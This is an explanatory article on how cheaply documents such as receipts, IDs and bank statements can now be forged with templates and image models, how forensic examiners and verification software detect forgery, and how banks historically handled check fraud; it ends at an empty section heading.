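# Can multimodal models verify documents that are cheap to forge?

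## What is being verified, and how cheap has forgery become?

Document verification means deciding whether a receipt, bank statement, payslip, invoice or identity card submitted as evidence is genuine. Lenders, insurers, employers and auditors all do this, often from pictures and PDFs. Software increasingly does the first check, and sometimes the only one. Some of this software uses vision-language models, which are general AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. A document's verifier is the person or system that decides whether to accept it, and its issuer is the body named on it as its source, such as a bank, shop, employer or state. Image generators can alter or invent such a document for cents, which affects how useful a verifier's skill at spotting forgeries is.

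Expense claims are a small-scale example of document verification. An employee uploads a photograph of a $48 restaurant receipt and asks for reimbursement. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, Kunal Verma, technology chief of AppZen, which sells software for auditing such claims, described an employee who submitted 45 fake receipts averaging just under $50 each, for a total of a little under $2,250.

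For each of those receipts, the verifier has a picture showing a merchant's name, a date, some items, tax and a total, perhaps with creases and the edge of a table. It also has the claim form and the employee's earlier claims, and it may have metadata, the data in a file about the device or program that made it. It does not have the paper receipt or the restaurant's till record, and it cannot see how the file was made. If the employee paid with a company card, the employer also has a card record, which came from the bank rather than the employee. If the employee paid in cash, the picture may be the only evidence. A lender with a bank statement attached to a loan application is in much the same position, because it has a PDF about the account but cannot see the account itself.

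### Origin, integrity and truth

Calling a document "genuine" can mean that the stated issuer produced it (origin), that no one has altered it since (integrity), or that its statements are correct (truth). The same file can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

A shell company can send an invoice for work that nobody did. The invoice does come from the company named on it, and nobody has altered it, so an examiner could find nothing wrong with the file. *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*, by Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues, lists shell-company invoices among the older accounting frauds, along with the simpler fraud of submitting one legitimate invoice for payment several times. In the second case, even the statements in the invoice are true, and only the repeated request for payment is false. Employees can also use genuine receipts to claim personal spending. In a 2026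 survey for Emburse, a company that sells expense software, 27% of US employees admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses because of their finances, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI*. Many of those claims presumably included genuine receipts.

A forged receipt can also record a real purchase. In the same survey, 6% of US respondents said they had used AI to replace a lost receipt for something they had really bought. The origin of such a receipt is false, although the details printed on it may be accurate. A detector would be correct to flag it as a forgery, but the employer may not have lost any money.

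Inspecting a file therefore helps mainly to verify its origin and integrity. It can show that the contents are false only when they contradict each other, for instance when the items do not add up to the total. Otherwise, to check whether the contents are true, the verifier needs information from outside the file, such as a card record or out-of-band confirmation (checking with the issuer or an authoritative record through a channel the submitter does not control).

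### Kinds of forgery

A physical counterfeit is a false object, such as a printed card or sheet of paper. One man in Indianapolis made more than 30,000 fake driver's licences and other IDs between 2019 and 2023 and mailed them to customers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Indiana. A photograph of such a card is itself authentic, and any signs that the card is fake have to be visible in the photograph.

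A wholly generated document is an image made entirely by a generative model, with no physical document or other original behind it. In a field edit, someone changes one item in a genuine document, such as an amount or a date, so nearly everything the verifier examines is authentic. A native-file edit changes the original digital file, usually a PDF, rather than a picture of it, so the PDF reader can draw the new figure as sharply as the figures around it. Any trace is likely to be in the file's internal structure, which the verifier can't examine from a printout or screenshot.

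Template services don't fit neatly into any of these definitions. They start from a copy of a real document and replace the name, date and photograph, which amounts to a field edit of every field at once. Journalists and researchers often call the results AI-generated even when AI made only part of them.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of attack on identity card checks. In a presentation attack, someone holds a forged card, a printout or a screen up to a camera. In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds a manipulated image directly into the system. The distinction matters to a bank whose app requires a live photograph, but much less for receipts and bank statements, because an upload form accepts any file.

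### Recall, false positive rate and AUC

Suppose an employer receives 100 receipts, 10 of them forgeries, and a verifier flags 17 as suspicious.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Genuine receipts | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of forgeries that the verifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine documents that it wrongly flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The employer can't judge from these two rates alone how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of forgeries among all the documents submitted. In this example the base rate is 10%, which is probably higher than the real rate for receipts, and still only 8 of the 17 flagged receipts are forgeries, so a flag is wrong slightly more often than it is right. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because this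 verifier gets 89 of 100 receipts right, while one that accepted every receipt would get 90.

Many detectors give each document a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a document counts as suspicious. A lower cut-off catches more forgeries but also flags more genuine receipts. AUC ("area under the curve") evaluates the scores without a cut-off. It is the chance that the detector scores a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 10 forgeries and 90 genuine receipts make 900 possible pairs, and if the forgery has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.9.

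A detector with a good AUC can still miss many forgeries at a false positive rate that a business can tolerate. A company that handles a million genuine receipts a month gets 1,000 false alarms from a false positive rate of only 0.1%, and the AUC alone does not show how many forgeries the detector still catches at that setting. Papers on identity cards often use a different measure. Das and colleagues report APCER, the share of attacks that a system accepts as genuine. This is one minus recall, so an APCER of 25% means a recall of 75%.

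### What a forgery costs

Before generative models, a good forgery mainly took skill and time. Thornton and colleagues describe people doctoring receipts and invoices with basic image editors, word processors and cut-and-paste, and note that convincing fakes were hard to produce in volume. Identity documents took longer. Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, interviewed Yuriy Nazarenko, who began by altering passport scans by hand and needed up to a week for a single high-quality document. A forensic investigator quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* says the difficulty of using Photoshop used to keep people out of expense fraud but no longer does.

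Forged documents had become much cheaper to buy without any help from AI, because a template site can sell one forger's work to many buyers. TechTreek, a site run from Bangladesh, charged $12 for a US passport template, $9.37 for a Social Security card and $14.05 for a Montana driver's licence, according to *Man Charged with Operating Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Montana Driver's Licenses* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Montana). Prosecutors allege that the site took more than $2.9 million from more than 1,400 customers over four years. No court has tested those figures, but they average roughly $2,000 a customer, which suggests that people bought in bulk. A rival site, VerifTools, sold counterfeit licences and passports from $9. The FBI linked about $6.4 million in proceeds to it, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents*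 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, August 2025). Neither office attributes the forgeries to AI. Other template sites were the usual source of fake expense receipts until AI took over, according to Gaetano (2026) in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*.

#### OnlyFake

OnlyFake, the website Nazarenko later built, came between the template trade and today's image models. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where 'Neural Networks' Churn Out Fake IDs* made it public in 2024. The reporters had the site produce an image of a California driver's licence, with details they chose, that appeared to be lying on a carpet. They used another of its IDs to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Each ID cost $15 and took minutes to produce. Former OKX employees have since said that the exchange tightened its checks after the experiment.

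AI played a smaller role in OnlyFake than the site's advertising suggested. Nazarenko told Cox that he first worked by hand, then made templates, then built a website that filled them in automatically, and added generative AI once it became mainstream. Antipov (2026) specifies in *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН*, a Russian summary of the interview, that the neural networks made faces and backgrounds so that the pictures would look real. A typical late OnlyFake passport was therefore probably a template with some generated parts, but Das and colleagues count all of the site's output as AI-generated.

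Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025, and in February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers could order licences for all fifty states and passports for the United States and about 56 other countries, as a flat scan or as a photograph on a surface such as a table. The office also says they could order packages of up to 1,000. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. In June 2026 the court credited the twelve months he had already spent in custody, and he gave his account of the business in November, after his release.

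Nobody has published a firm count of the IDs Nazarenko sold through OnlyFake. Prosecutors say he sold at least about 10,000 between 2021 and 2024, while the site claimed up to 20,000 a day. At the list price, $1.2 million corresponds to 80,000 IDs, or more if many buyers took the bulk discount. The true total was therefore probably above the prosecutors' minimum, and the site's claim looks like advertising. In February 2024 a United Nations panel of experts wrote to OnlyFake that North Korean IT workers were using its documents to register on freelance job sites and payment systems under false names. Antipov reports that Nazarenko declined to give the panel the information it wanted.

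OnlyFake charged $15, more than VerifTools' starting price of $9. OnlyFake's customers got a finished picture in a realistic setting within minutes, by the hundred if they wanted, and didn't have to learn any editing.

#### Image models and agents

General image models have since cut the price much further. People who use a free chatbot pay nothing, and OpenAI charges developers between $0.009 and $0.20 an image for an older model, depending on quality and size, according to its *GPT Image 1.5* page. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Images 2.0 Is a Real Leap With a Real Price Tag* reports that a square high-quality image cost $0.133 with that model and $0.211 with its successor in April 2026. The higher price was still about a seventieth of what OnlyFake charged. Newer models bill by the token, the unit in which they produce output, and OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page lists a rate of $30 per million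 image tokens. At that rate, a square high-quality image would cost 12 or 13 cents if the newer model uses about as many tokens as the older one, whose prices imply roughly 4,150.

Image editing has improved along with generation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), the model released in September 2026 follows editing instructions more reliably over several rounds and better preserves the subjects of a reference photo. These abilities are useful for editing product photographs, but they are also what someone needs to change a field on a document. OpenAI says its image models produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, so any forged documents are mixed in with a very large number of ordinary images. Editing a document's native file doesn't require an image model. An AI agent that can write code and rewrite files can in principle change a field in a PDF directly,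 at the cost of a few minutes of model time.

Costs this low change which frauds are worth committing. Few people would spend an evening in Photoshop, or $12 and some effort on a template, to claim back a $48 lunch they never ate, unless they meant to do it many times. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports AppZen figures that fit this reasoning, with AI-generated fake receipts averaging about $100 each and older template-based ones $182. Verma has another explanation, that employees deliberately keep the amounts below companies' automatic-approval limits, and both explanations may well be true.

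When OpenAI gave its GPT-4o model an image generator, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* pointed out that as forgeries multiply, more will get through even if verifiers keep catching the same proportion. The Decoder expected the worst trouble where checks are cursory, as with small compensation claims, rental payment histories and the first screening of job applicants.

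### How common AI forgeries are

Most of the available numbers come from companies that sell detection or expense software, and are generally counts of what those companies' own products flagged. They cover expense claims far more than loans or insurance.

AppZen reports the steepest change. None of the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025 were AI-generated receipts. The share was roughly 14% that September, according to PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem for Businesses*, and 70.8% by mid-May 2026. The 2026 figure is a share of the fakes that AppZen's software caught and excludes fraud committed with real receipts, so the claim that circulated in June 2026, that it was 71% of expense fraud, is wrong. Verma says that fake receipts of all kinds are still "an extremely small percentage" of what employees submit. The 2026 share is based on 1,471 AI-generated receipts,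 worth $148,143 in total, from 745 employees at 174 companies, or about 8.5 receipts per company.

The starting count of zero is also hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody at those companies was using AI to make receipts in March 2025, or perhaps the software could not yet recognise them, and some of the later rise may reflect better detection. PYMNTS asserts that an AI-generated receipt leaves nothing to detect in the image. That conflicts with the 1,471 that AppZen flagged, unless the software caught them all by other means, such as merchant details or the pattern of claims.

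SAP Concur, another expense platform, offers something closer to a base rate. It flagged about 1% of receipts as potentially AI-generated, according to Skift's *Business Travel Faces a Deluge of AI-Generated Expense Fraud* (2025). But a checker with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 1% of receipts even if all of them were genuine, so nobody can estimate the number of forgeries from the flags without knowing that rate.

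Emburse's survey suggests a much bigger problem. In it, 40% of the US employees who responded had used AI to make a fake receipt: 19% to invent a purchase, 15% to inflate one and 6% to replace a lost receipt. This is hard to reconcile with AppZen's 745 offenders at 174 companies, even if AppZen's detector misses most fakes. Thornton and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 24% of employees admitted to expense fraud of any kind. The samples and questions differ, and respondents may have answered imprecisely, but a 40% rate for one method needs more support than a single poll commissioned by a company that sells tools to combat the problem.

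Official sources are more cautious and give fewer numbers. In November 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024) issued an alert on deepfakes, its term for highly realistic content made by generative AI. FinCEN said that banks had been filing more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving altered or invented driver's licences and passports. It also said that criminals had opened accounts with such documents and used them to receive and launder money from other schemes, including loan fraud. FinCEN sells no detector, and US banks are legally required to report suspicious activity, so the alert is better evidence than a vendor's press release that the problem is real. However, it contains no counts, so it doesn't show how large the problem is. The reports are also of suspected deepfakes, which banks often noticed only when they rechecked the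 documents of customers whose accounts they had already opened.

The alert shows that forged identity documents play some part in loan fraud, but not how many loan applicants submit doctored payslips or bank statements. The large loss figures cited in this field don't show this either. Das and colleagues repeat an estimate that identity fraud cost 18 million Americans about $27 billion in 2024, but identity fraud includes thefts in which nobody forged a document. Insurers receive many of the same receipts and invoices as expense departments, but AppZen's percentages don't apply to them because policyholders claim rarely, claim larger amounts, and have different reasons to cheat. A lender or insurer could estimate its own base rate by confirming a random sample of the documents it had accepted with their issuers.

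## How do forensic document examiners detect forgery?

Forensic document examiners work out who wrote a document, how they produced it and whether anyone has changed it since. They work in police and government laboratories or in private practice, and often have to defend their conclusions in court. Unlike an expense auditor looking at an uploaded receipt, they usually have the physical document and samples to compare it with that everyone accepts as genuine.

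### From questioned document to conclusion

Suppose a bank tries to enforce a loan guarantee, and the supposed guarantor denies having signed it. The guarantee is the questioned document, and that person's undisputed signatures are the known samples. Examiners call their usual procedure ACE-V, for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. *Forensic Handwriting Examination and Human Factors* (2021), an expert group's report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), breaks it into smaller steps.

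The examiner starts with the questioned document alone. If it is a copy, the examiner asks for the original and may travel to a court or law office to see it. If the writing contains too little information to compare, as with a few tick marks or a badly blurred signature, the examiner stops and reports "no conclusion", ideally before seeing the known samples or hearing anything about the dispute. Otherwise the examiner notes features such as letter construction, proportions, slant, spacing, pen lifts and the smoothness of the line, and how much each varies.

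The known samples go through the same analysis. Everyday writing, such as old cheques and forms, is often better than writing produced on request, because someone who knows the purpose may disguise their handwriting. Textbooks recommend between 6 and 20 known signatures. The samples should also date from around the time of the questioned writing. Otherwise, according to the American Society of Questioned Document Examiners (ASQDE), an examiner can't rule out that a difference is due only to the passage of time.

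The examiner waits until then to compare the two sets, signatures with signatures and capitals with capitals, and records which features are similar, dissimilar or absent. To evaluate the similarities, the examiner has to estimate how often the same writer would produce a match this close, and how often someone else would, by chance or by imitation. These estimates come from training and experience. According to the NIST group, nobody has rigorously studied how the relevant features vary within and between writers.

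An exact match can also suggest forgery, because no one writes the same thing twice in exactly the same way. If the signature on the guarantee fits precisely over one on an old cheque, someone probably copied it from the cheque. Finally, a second examiner checks the conclusion.

### Ink, paper and print

In the United States, an examiner who wants certification in questioned documents must show competence in ink comparison, alterations, printing processes and indented writing, as well as handwriting.

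Forensic document examiners can use a video spectral comparator, an instrument that photographs a document under a range of wavelengths, including infrared and ultraviolet. Two black inks may look identical in daylight, but under infrared light one may disappear while the other stays dark. If someone has turned a 1 into a 7 with a different pen, the added stroke may stand out.

Writing on a pad also presses faint grooves into the sheets below. An electrostatic detection device attracts toner to these grooves, making them visible. A diary page dated March that has impressions from an entry dated June was probably not written in March. The San Diego police laboratory tests both kinds of instrument with controls before use, according to its *Questioned Documents Unit Manual* (City of San Diego, 2019). The order of tests also matters, because the chemicals that reveal fingerprints can ruin ink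 and indentation evidence.

Examiners also magnify the paper and printing to help determine how a document was made. An inkjet printer, for example, leaves irregular dots, while a laser printer fuses toner to the surface. Makers of identity documents choose materials and processes that are hard to imitate. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) describes cards made of secure paper or polycarbonate, printed or laser-engraved by several methods that each leave a distinct texture. It also describes iridescent inks with a grainy glitter. Holograms, microprint (text too small to read comfortably without a lens) and the electronic chips in many passports also make imitation harder.

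### How accurate examiners are

The largest test of examiners so far covers only handwriting. For *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) recruited 86 practising examiners and assigned each of them 100 comparisons over about ten months. Each comparison had one questioned sample, usually about half a page long, and up to five samples from one known writer. The same person had written the questioned and known samples in 44 of the 100 comparisons, but the examiners didn't know that proportion. They chose one of five answers for each comparison. The researchers collected 6,576 answers, not counting repeats.

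| Examiner's answer | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably written by the known writer | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably not written by the known writer | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The researchers report a false positive rate of 3.1% and a false negative rate of 1.1%, where a "positive" means that the examiner attributed the writing to the known writer. For the loan guarantee, a false positive would mean accepting a signature that someone else wrote, which is a missed forgery. If the bank treated both "not written" and "probably not written" as flags, the examiners would have a recall of 77.4% and would wrongly flag 3.2% of genuine samples.

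Those two figures are only a rough guide to detecting forgery, because the study included no forgeries. The researchers chose pairs of different writers whose natural handwriting looked alike, and included no signatures. A practised imitation might be harder to detect than a chance resemblance, or easier if the forger drew the letters slowly and the line wavered.

Twins were the hardest case for examiners, who wrongly gave the firm answer "written" (meaning that one person wrote both samples) in 8.7% of comparisons between twins, against 2.5% for other pairs of writers. One pair of twins accounted for 23 of these errors, counting repeat viewings. Examiners rated 19 of those 23 comparisons easy or very easy.

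Eight examiners made 61 of the 114 firm false positives. Examiners with at least two years of supervised training gave fewer firm answers than the rest, but their "written" answers were right more often (95.2% compared with 89.6%). Years of experience had no detectable effect.

#### The dispute over the error rate

Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that 3.1% is too low. He left out inconclusive answers, counted wrong "probably written" answers as errors, and arrived at 8.2%. When he included only examiners who had completed every comparison, the rate was 9.1%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that examiners use "probably" to signal weaker evidence, and that no single error rate can summarise the results. They also corrected his 8.2% to 9.3%, a figure they had already given in an appendix. The table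 supports the correction, since 7.9% of answers were wrong and 85.3% reached a conclusion, and 7.9 divided by 85.3 is 9.3%.

Both calculations are legitimate, but they measure different things. A court can weigh a "probably", but an employer has to either pay a claim or refuse it. A wrong "probably genuine" is therefore likely to cost as much as a wrong "genuine", so Kukucka's approach is more useful for employers.

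Requiring a second examiner to agree would prevent most false matches, but it would also lose many correct ones. When one examiner wrongly answered "written", another examiner looking at the same samples gave the same answer only 7.9% of the time. If a laboratory reported a firm match only when two examiners had reached it independently, false positives would fall from 3.1% to roughly 0.25%. Correct firm matches would also fall, from 54% to about 32%, because examiners often disagree about how strong the evidence is. Kukucka adds that reviews in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer are rare in practice.

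#### What NIST's expert group recommended

Before these results appeared, the NIST group had recommended more studies of this kind, in which researchers know the right answers and test whether examiners reach them. It also recommended large public databases of handwriting features, so that examiners could use data to judge how rare or common a feature is.

Several recommendations deal with bias. An examiner who has heard that the guarantor has a history of fraud may see the signature differently, so the group said every laboratory must have a written procedure for controlling what examiners learn about a case. It also said examiners should explicitly weigh at least two competing explanations, such as "the guarantor signed this" and "someone else did".

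The group also said that examiners must not testify that one person wrote something to the exclusion of everyone else, or that errors are impossible. Their reports should list the limitations of the examination and any known error rates, or say that no rate is known. None of these recommendations is specific to handwriting, but few companies that verify uploaded documents give their customers that much information about an individual decision.

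### What a copy leaves out

Professional standards treat a copy as second-best. SWGDOC (2013), a working group that wrote standards for American examiners, told them to request the original whenever they received anything else. If they couldn't get it, they were to judge whether the best available reproduction showed the significant details clearly enough. If it did, they were to examine it as far as its quality allowed; otherwise, they were to stop. AAFS's *ANSI/ASB Standard 070* (2022) has since replaced that standard and also includes procedures for judging whether the material is sufficient.

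According to Forensic Science Simplified, a guide for non-specialists, every copying step loses some information, and a copy may not reproduce flaws in the original. Copying degrades some kinds of evidence much more than others.

| Evidence | With the original | With a phone photo or scan |
|---|---|---|
| Letter shapes, slant and spacing | Visible | Mostly survive if the image is sharp |
| Pen pressure and pen lifts | Visible under magnification and angled light | Survive in part, at high resolution |
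| Ink under infrared or ultraviolet | Measurable | Lost |
| Indented writing | Recoverable | Lost, except for deep marks that catch the light |
| Paper | Measurable thickness, fibres and fluorescence | Only colour, creases and visible texture |
| Printing process | Identifiable under magnification | Survives only at high resolution |
| Holograms and colour-shifting ink | Change as the examiner tilts the document | One fixed view |

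The handwriting results fit this pattern. Hicklin and colleagues gave examiners only digital images, at 300 pixels per inch, and the examiners still did fairly well. Handwriting is therefore the evidence most likely to remain usable in a good scan, but a printed payslip or till receipt has little or no handwriting.

Copies also make some forgeries easier. The NIST group warns examiners to look for "cut and paste" entries, particularly in documents that aren't originals. A signature pasted onto paper has edges, or is toner where there should be ink, but on a photocopy it may look like every other mark on the page. Clients usually want to know how the signature got into the document, but an examiner who suspects pasting may be able to tell them only who wrote it.

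When a bank statement is downloaded as a PDF, the file itself is the original, so nearly everything in the table is irrelevant to it. The evidence is in the file's internal structure instead of in ink and paper. A screenshot loses that structure, leaving only the visible contents and any statistical traces of editing in the pixels.

An upload also usually arrives without known samples. The examiner in the guarantee case can ask for twenty signatures, but an expense auditor rarely has even one undisputed receipt from the same restaurant and the same week. A large lender, though, may have thousands of statements from the same bank and could learn what genuine ones look like. That would help it detect a wholly generated statement with the wrong font or layout, but would help much less with a field edit, which keeps the genuine font and layout.

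### Can image generators imitate security features?

Vinogradov approached generated identity documents as a document examiner would, and concluded that the risk of forensically convincing fakes "may be overestimated". He tried to make licences from text descriptions alone, place a clean card template in a realistic scene, replace a portrait and add lines of text. The models he tested included Stable Diffusion, Qwen, Flux-2 and Nano Banana Pro. For the editing tests he used his own identity documents, which he could not publish, and ordinary plastic cards with a generic hologram he had added.

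The licences made from text alone had obvious faults, including nonsense lettering and misshapen fingers. Several models put bears on a "California" licence. The editing tests produced subtler errors. When models placed a card on a table or in a hand, they smoothed out the fine patterns of its security features, distorted small letters and sometimes got the card's size wrong. Portraits meant to look laser-engraved looked like grey digital photographs, and imitation inkjet portraits had no visible printing dots. Models also damaged microprint and background patterns outside the area they were meant to change.

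These observations are useful, but they can't show how many of the generated images an examiner would catch in ordinary work, or how many genuine cards the same examiner would reject. Vinogradov inspected the images himself, knowing they were generated. He did not mix them with genuine documents or ask other examiners to judge them.

#### What remains at low resolution

Vinogradov concedes that blur, compression, poor light and low resolution hide the details on which his conclusion depends. A standard identity card is 85.6 millimetres wide. If it spans 1,000 pixels in an uploaded photo, each millimetre gets about 12 pixels, and a microprinted letter 0.2 millimetres high is just over two pixels tall. Nobody can read a letter that small or distinguish it from a generated smudge. If the card spans 3,500 pixels, the letter is about eight pixels tall and may be legible, as long as the photo is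 in focus and the upload form doesn't compress it heavily.

At the lower resolution, a verifier can't treat missing microprint as a sign of forgery, because photos of genuine cards would lack it too. Vinogradov's finding therefore holds for a verifier who has the card, or a very good image of it, but not for one who accepts any legible snapshot. A forger can also deliberately send a poor image, unless the verifier rejects such images.

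Real frauds haven't needed fakes good enough to fool a forensic examiner. Vinogradov believes an expert could still tell OnlyFake and VerifTools fakes from genuine documents. But one OnlyFake image got past OKX's check because the check didn't examine the features an expert would have used.

Vinogradov's conclusion also barely applies to most of the documents that employers and lenders receive. Restaurant receipts and PDF payslips, for example, have no holograms or engraved portraits. To forge one, a generator only has to produce plausible text, numbers and layout, perhaps with some creases, and he found that generators already reproduce general appearance well.

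#### Newer image models

The study dates from January 2026, and there seems to be no comparable forensic test of models released since. Some of the faults it lists, such as garbled text and deformed hands, are probably temporary, because they annoy ordinary customers and developers have good reason to fix them. The editing improvements that OpenAI reports for its September 2026 model could also reduce accidental damage around an edit, though nobody appears to have measured this on identity documents.

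Developers have less reason to reproduce the dot pattern of an inkjet portrait or the exact texture of a polycarbonate card, so errors in these details may persist longer. But Vinogradov tested the published models without further training. He warns that a determined forger could use other image-processing techniques to imitate some material textures, or hide the errors in a poor-quality photo.

Vinogradov recommends that verifiers set a minimum resolution and ask for a short video of the document as the customer tilts it, as Singapore's financial regulator has suggested. A real hologram changes with the angle, and a single generated image can't reproduce that. But he examined only still images, so it is unclear whether a video model could imitate the change well enough to pass.

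## What did banks do when checks became easy to forge?

A check is a written order telling a bank to pay someone from the writer's account. Suppose a company (the account holder) mails a check to a plumber (the payee). The plumber endorses the check by signing the back and deposits it at his own bank (the depositary bank), which collects the money from the company's bank (the paying bank). A thief can forge the company's signature, change the payee's name or the amount, or forge the plumber's endorsement.

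Worried about fraud, the first European banks refused written orders and required payer and payee to come to the bank and give the instruction aloud, according to *The Evolution of the Check as a Means of Payment* (Quinn and Roberds, 2008). Checks spread anyway because they were convenient, but Venice banned them in 1526 after many frauds. Most dictionaries trace the word "check" to the counterfoil, a part of the document kept as a safeguard against forgery. Modern banks relied on signatures and special paper for a long time before returning to this idea of comparing a document with a separate record.

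### Signatures and who bears the loss

Banks traditionally kept a card with each customer's signature, and a clerk compared it with the signature on each incoming check. Like a document examiner, the clerk worked from a known sample, but quickly and without a microscope. Some forgeries got through, and someone had to bear the loss.

In *Price v. Neal* (1762), an English court decided who bears the loss when someone pays a forged order. John Price had paid Neal for two bills of exchange, an older kind of payment order, that appeared to come from a man named Sutton. A forger named Lee had signed Sutton's name on both and, according to Quimbee's *Price v. Neal*, was later hanged. Price sued Neal to get his money back. Neal's lawyer, quoted in Woodward's *The Law of Quasi Contracts*, blamed Price for not checking whether Sutton had drawn the bill. Price lost. *Price v. Neal Under the N. I. L*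 (1930) sets out the resulting rule that someone who pays a forged order can't recover the money, even if they believed the signature was genuine.

The rule largely survives in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states have adopted with some variations. A bank that pays a forged check can in principle demand the money back, but not from anyone who gave something of value for the check in good faith. According to the official comment reprinted in the D.C. Code, such a person usually exists, so the bank usually cannot recover the money from whoever received it.

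Different rules apply to altered checks and forged endorsements, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explains in *J. Walter Thompson U.S.A., Inc. v. Bank of America Corporation* (2008).

| Fraud | Who usually bears the loss | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Forged signature of the account holder | Paying bank | It should know its own customer's signature |
| Forged endorsement | Whoever took the check from the forger, often the depositary bank | It should know the signature of the person depositing the check |
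| Altered payee or amount | Whoever took the check from the wrongdoer, often the depositary bank | It sees the altered check first |

The account holder isn't in the table because a bank may charge an account only for payments its customer authorised. If the bank pays an altered check, it normally has to refund the customer, however careful it was. It can then recover the money from the banks that passed the check along, since each guarantees that the check is unaltered.

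#### When the account holder has been careless

Account holders can lose this protection through their own negligence. English judges reached that conclusion in 1827 in *Young v. Grote*. In one example from the Code's official comment, also in the D.C. Code, a company types a check for $10 and leaves a wide space after the figure and the word. The payee adds "thousand" and three zeros, and the bank pays $10,000. In another, an employer keeps a rubber signature stamp and blank checks in an unlocked drawer. In both examples, a court could refuse the account holder a refund, or divide the loss if the bank had been careless too.

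Customers must also read their bank statements. A customer who overlooks a forgery that a reasonable person would have noticed can lose the right to a refund for later forgeries by the same forger. The customer has a reasonable time, up to 30 days, to report the first one. But a statement may list only each check's number, amount and payment date, and a customer normally can't detect a changed payee from that list, according to the official comment in the D.C. Code. The Code also bars claims over altered checks after one year. In BankersOnline's *Limitations on Check Alteration Claim* (2002), someone asked about a company check whose payee a thief had washed off and replaced two years earlier. The company had only just located the original, and under the general rule its claim was too late.

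These rules gave each party a reason to guard against particular frauds. Paying banks had most reason to look for forged signatures, while depositary banks had most reason to find out who was making a deposit. Businesses had to protect their blank checks and fill out checks so that they were hard to alter.

### Defences in the paper

Businesses could buy machines to protect the amount written on a check. The Todd company, founded in 1899, made the hand-operated Protectograph, which marked a check with a hard-to-alter impression. By about 1916 its check-writing machines were printing amounts in two colours, according to Museo Nicolis' *G.W. Todd & Co. Protectograph, Model H, 1915, USA*. Other machines cut or perforated the amount into the paper, so a forger would have to repair holes as well as remove ink. Printers also sold safety paper, which changes colour or loses its background pattern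 when someone applies bleach or solvent.

These measures made it harder to turn $10 into $10,000. They didn't help if a thief stole blank checks and forged the signature, and a machine that protected only the amount left the payee's name as easy to change as before.

#### Magnetic ink and the end of routine inspection

The next important change was meant to speed up check processing. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, handled about 900 million checks in 1929, 4 billion in 1960 and 16 billion in 1980, according to Federal Reserve History's *Check Payments* (2023). Around 1950, one operator with a sorting machine could process 1,300 an hour. In 1961 and 1962 the Federal Reserve adopted magnetic ink for the line at the bottom of a check, which includes the bank's routing number and the customer's account number. Machines could read that line, and output rose to 33,000 checks an hour per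 employee and eventually to as many as 100,000.

Magnetic ink made crude copies a little harder to use, because a machine can't read ordinary ink magnetically. But anyone can buy magnetic toner for a laser printer. More importantly, magnetic ink let banks process most checks without anyone looking at them. If clerks had spent ten seconds on each of the 16 billion checks in 1980, the work would have taken about 44 million hours, or roughly 22,000 people working full time for a year.

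The Uniform Commercial Code eventually allowed banks that process checks automatically to pay them without examining each one, provided they follow their own procedures and those procedures are reasonably close to general banking practice. This rule is part of the Code's definition of ordinary care, which NCLC's *Uniform Commercial Code Provisions on Checking* (2019) reprints. Some courts had treated failing to look at a check as negligence in itself, and the official comment rejects that view. The rule matters mainly when a customer's carelessness has contributed to the loss and the bank would otherwise have to share it. In an ordinary forgery case, the paying bank still has to refund its customer. Banks could therefore stop inspecting most checks if they were willing to absorb the resulting losses, which for small checks was often cheaper than paying clerks.

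#### Desktop publishing and chemical washing

In the 1980s and 1990s, personal computers, scanners and laser printers let people print convincing company checks at home. A forger needed the company's logo, account number and routing number, which appear on every check the company sends out. Companies that print checks responded by adding features that were hard to copy, such as watermarks visible against the light, microprinting, and backgrounds that show the word "VOID" when photocopied.

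A clerk holding the paper could use these features to recognise a counterfeit printed from scratch. They are much less useful against washing, the check version of a field edit, in which a thief removes the ink from a stolen check with chemicals and writes in a new payee or amount. The watermark and microprinting on a washed check are genuine because the paper is genuine, and the signature may be too. Safety paper may stain where the solvent touched it, but someone has to look at the paper to see the stain.

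### What Check 21 changed

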